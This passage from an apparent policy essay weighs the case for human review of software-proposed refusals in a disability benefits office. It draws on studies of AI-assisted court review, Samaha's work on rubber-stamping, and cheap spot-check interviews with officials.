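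Defenders of individual review reply that officials add facts the system lacks. An agency can study a model carefully before approving it and still not know that page 31 of a particular file is a poor scan. When staff in Allegheny County could consult the original records, they overrode faulty scores more often than sound ones. Newer evidence comes from courts, which may rule by default against someone who does not respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and that the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses. Green himself objects that algorithms apply rigid rules to people whose circumstances differ, and someone has to notice those differences.

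The reply only works for officials who have the records and the time to use them. In the student-prediction experiment, people who saw a wrong AI prediction did far worse than people with the same facts and no AI. A department could also give the software some of the facts that officials now add, for instance by buying a better scanner. The case for human review would weaken as the software missed less. Green is therefore right to demand evidence before adoption, but this does not make individual review pointless. An office can justify the system in advance and still review claims where its own tests show that officials correct more errors than they introduce.

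The legal scholar Adam Samaha questions whether signing something without much thought is always wrong. He defines rubber-stamping as following another actor's view without serious second thought while keeping the formal authority to decide. The abstract of his article *Rubber Stamps* (2025), reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, calls the case against the practice "surprisingly limited". In a Jotwell review of the article, Daniel Walters explains that rubber-stamping can be rational when officials have more decisions than they can consider, especially when the decisions are low priority. For example, a minister who signs hundreds of routine papers relies on civil servants who have read them.

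The benefits office may have no such reader. If the software proposes a refusal and the official signs it unread, nobody has considered the claimant's evidence. Refusing disability benefit is also not a low-priority decision. Samaha's argument is stronger for routine awards, but where the law allows, the office could let the software decide those openly and save officials the time spent signing. Having an official sign them anyway would only make them look reviewed.

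Samaha also warns that the most effective remedies tend to cost the most. He includes audits of thoughtfulness and live explanations among these, and finds that personal sign-offs and waiting periods have limited effects. Cheap software that writes reasons makes rubber-stamping harder to detect. A benefits manager could require live explanations for a few claims each week. Soon after the decision, and without warning, the manager would ask the official which page mattered most and what would have changed the result. Ten five-minute conversations would take 50 minutes of officials' time.
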